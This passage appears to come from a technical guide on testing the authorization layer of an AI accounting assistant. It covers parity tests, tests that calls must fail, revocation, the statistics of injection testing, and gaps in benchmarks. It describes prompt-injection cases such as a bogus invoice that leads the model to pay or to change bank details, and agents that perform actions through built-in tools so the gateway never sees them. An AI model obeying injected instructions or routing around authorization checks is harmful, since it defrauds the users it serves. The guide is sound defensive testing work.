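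For payments, the company can log the arguments in readable form because its accounts contain the same information. For `get_invoice`, it can log the invoice number and a keyed hash, and keep an encrypted copy of the result for a limited time. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that can erase a person's encrypted data from its log without deleting the record, which keeps the hash chain intact.

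### The parity suite: 36 cases, 72 requests

A parity test sends the same request directly to the API and through the tool, and compares the results. The assistant has four tools. The company chooses three roles, all based in the North region, and three kinds of object: records from the North region, from the South region, and from a sister company that uses the same accounting system. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cases and 72 requests. The company's policy allows these direct requests:

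| Operation | Accounts payable clerk | Supplier records clerk | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | North | North | North and South |
| `get_invoice` | North | North | North and South |
| `pay_invoice` | None | None | None |
| `update_bank_details` | None | North and South | None |

Each test invoice is for 6,000 euros, which exceeds the clerk's payment limit, so the API should refuse all nine payment cases. In total, it should accept 10 of the 36 direct requests. The company should then repeat the payment cases with invoices for 1,840 euros, because at 6,000 euros the amount limit could hide a faulty region check. In this second test, only the clerk's payment in the North region should succeed.

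The core of the test is short:

```python
for role, tool, obj in product(ROLES, TOOLS, OBJECTS):
    reset_test_data()
    direct = send_to_api(role, tool, obj)
    reset_test_data()
    via_tool = send_to_tool_server(role, tool, obj)

    if via_tool.allowed:
        assert direct.allowed
        assert via_tool.data <= direct.data
```

Any case that only the tool allows is a defect. The last line also catches a tool that returns fields or invoices the API leaves out. If only the API allows a case, parity holds, but a developer should check that the tool's restriction is intentional. The company should also compare the direct results with its policy table, because the parity test can't detect a mistake that the API and the tool share.

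Several details can make a faulty tool pass:

- The test must call the tool server itself. If it asks the model to make the call, the model may decline, and the faulty check never runs.
- It has to restore the data between the two requests. Otherwise the API may refuse the second payment only because the first one settled the invoice.
- It has to supply valid approvals and a broad task grant, so that a missing approval doesn't hide a missing permission check.
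- It should keep the tool server running when it changes users, since Huang and colleagues found servers that reuse one caller's authorization for the next.
- After a refused change, it should read the record again, because a server can return an error after it has already saved the change.

### Tests that a call must fail

The parity suite uses valid credentials throughout. A second set of tests changes one condition at a time:

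| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong audience | Sends the tool server Maya's valid token for the travel agency | The tool server returns 401 |
| Expired grant | Pays N-1042 just after the task grant expires | The API refuses, although Maya may still pay the invoice herself |
| Another user's state handle | Signs in as Olivia and executes Maya's batch 77 | The tool server refuses and reveals nothing about the batch |
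| Altered arguments | Changes the amount after Maya approves | The API refuses and voids the approval |
| Revoked rights | Removes Maya's right to pay while ten payments are waiting | The API refuses every payment it hasn't yet sent to the bank |

Each test needs a control in which the tester repeats the call with the condition restored, and that call must succeed. Without the control, a tool server that rejects every call would pass. The tester should also check that each refusal appears in the log.

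Canceling a task needs its own test. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent query a database for an hour but revokes the task after 45 minutes. Queries before the revocation must work, and a query at minute 50 must fail even if the agent still has its credentials. Canceling a task doesn't change Maya's own rights, so an API that checks only those rights would still accept the assistant's calls. The API also has to check whether the task is still active.

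Finally, the tester should look for ways around the checks. Kodathala connected two agent programs to an authorization gateway but left their built-in file, shell and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request. To test for this, the company can shut down the tool server, ask the assistant to pay an invoice, and confirm that it can't.

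### Test the model separately

All the tests so far cover fixed checks, so a single failure is a defect that the developer should fix before release. Tests of the model's behavior instead produce rates, which can change with the model, the system prompt or the wording of an attack.

Kodathala measured both how often models refused attacks and whether a gateway stopped them. Models with complete results refused between 38 and 100 percent of eight attack scenarios, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate first-time payment.

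The figure of zero shows only that the gateway's policy covered these attacks. The preprint's sole author tested his own system. He acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and call rates limit an injection that uses the current user's own authority. The bogus invoice N-1077 is an example of such an injection.

A tester can separate the two questions by replacing the model with a script that writes the calls an attacker would want. If the script can't pay N-1077 or change a bank account, the fixed checks hold even when the model fully obeys the attacker. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose measuring a defense by how much authority an instruction can reach if the model obeys it.

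### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent injection attempts against Maya's assistant and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A true success rate of about 1 percent is therefore still compatible with the result. For large numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same limit:

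| Attempts without a success | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper limit of one percent is still too high when an attacker can keep submitting invoices. If one of the tester's 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would have been about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester wrote ten attacks and ran each 30 times, the repetitions show how consistently the model resists those ten attacks, but little about how it would handle an eleventh. If each attack either always works or never does, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26 percent.

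The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover an adaptive attacker, who can observe each failure, change the text and keep whatever works. Suppose the model always obeys remarks in one unusual format, and one in 1,000 of the tester's attacks would use it. The chance that 300 random attempts all miss the format is 74 percent (0.999³⁰⁰). An attacker who discovers the format succeeds every time, even though the average success rate across the tester's attacks is 0.1 percent.

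More random attempts don't solve this problem. The company should also give a skilled tester, or a program that searches for attacks, access to the assistant's responses and a fixed amount of time. The report should state how much effort the tester spent and what the attacks achieved. If the tester finds nothing, that shows only that this amount of effort didn't produce a successful attack, and it doesn't set an upper limit on the success rate.

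### What benchmarks measure and leave out

Published benchmarks can help a company compare models, but they cover only part of the tool layer:

| Benchmark | What it measures | What its scores don't show |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success and completed tasks in workflows with injected instructions | Whether each call had valid authority from the user |
| InjecAgent | How often agents follow injected instructions, with direct harm and data theft counted separately | Whether delegation, revocation and audit records work |
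| CatchBench, configuration test | Whether a method detects agents with more permissions than their task needs | Whether the agent misuses those permissions |

None of these scores compares a tool call with the same user's direct request, so the company has to test parity itself. Surapani and colleagues list further properties an authorization benchmark should cover, such as whether permissions shrink at each hop, whether old authority stops working, whether someone can reconstruct the delegation chain from the log, and how many legitimate calls a defense blocks. Zhou and Zhang add that an evaluation should include unauthorized effects that remain possible, even if the agent didn't cause them during the test. For example, an assistant that never calls `update_bank_details` in 300 attempts may still hold a token that permits the call.

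A benchmark's overall score can hide large differences between data sources. Zhao ran CatchBench, a benchmark he helped develop, on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on OWASP guidance scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on the individual sources. A trivial method that flagged every configuration scored 0.601. Buyers should ask for the score on each source and the score of a similarly trivial method before relying on a benchmark result.

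### A review in order of priority

Surapani and colleagues end their review with eight questions to answer before deployment, and ask for evidence such as a policy, a log excerpt or a test result instead of an assurance. For Maya's assistant, the company could take them in this order:

| Priority | Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does any authorization decision depend on the model telling the truth? | A list showing the source of every value used in a decision, and the results of the scripted attacker test |
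| 2 | Does the system trace every important call to a named person? | A decoded token, the 72 parity results, and log records for a random sample of payments |
| 3 | Does a payment or message face an extra check after the agent reads untrusted text? | The log record of a refused payment for N-1077 |
| 4 | Can a person who isn't an expert understand what she is approving? | The confirmation page, and a trial in which employees explain what would happen if they approved |
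| 5 | Does revoking a task stop calls that are waiting or in progress? | The results of the revocation tests, with times |
| 6 | Can a user contest a completed action? | An exercise in which an uninvolved colleague reconstructs a payment and compares it with the bank statement |
| 7 | Is a sub-agent's authority readable and narrower than its parent's? | Both tokens, and a refused request for wider permissions |
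| 8 | Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires? | A list of tool pairs, with the rule that limits each risky combination |

The order is a judgment about this assistant, since the original list doesn't rank its questions. The first two lead because the other results mean little if the model can choose whose rights apply. Surapani and colleagues also consider identity and checks on every call essential, even for a single agent with fixed tools, and narrower delegation and limits on combined data less urgent there. Revocation ranks higher for Maya's company because her payments can wait overnight. A company with many sub-agents should move the seventh question up.

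Surapani and colleagues expect most deployments to have trouble with the first and last questions. For the last question, a reviewer with four tools has only six pairs to examine, but a reviewer with 40 tools has 780. The reviewer can start with tools that read confidential data and tools that send data out.

The company should run the fixed tests before every release and repeat the injection tests whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. A fifth tool would add nine cases to the parity suite and four pairs to the last question, so whoever adds the tool should also supply those tests.
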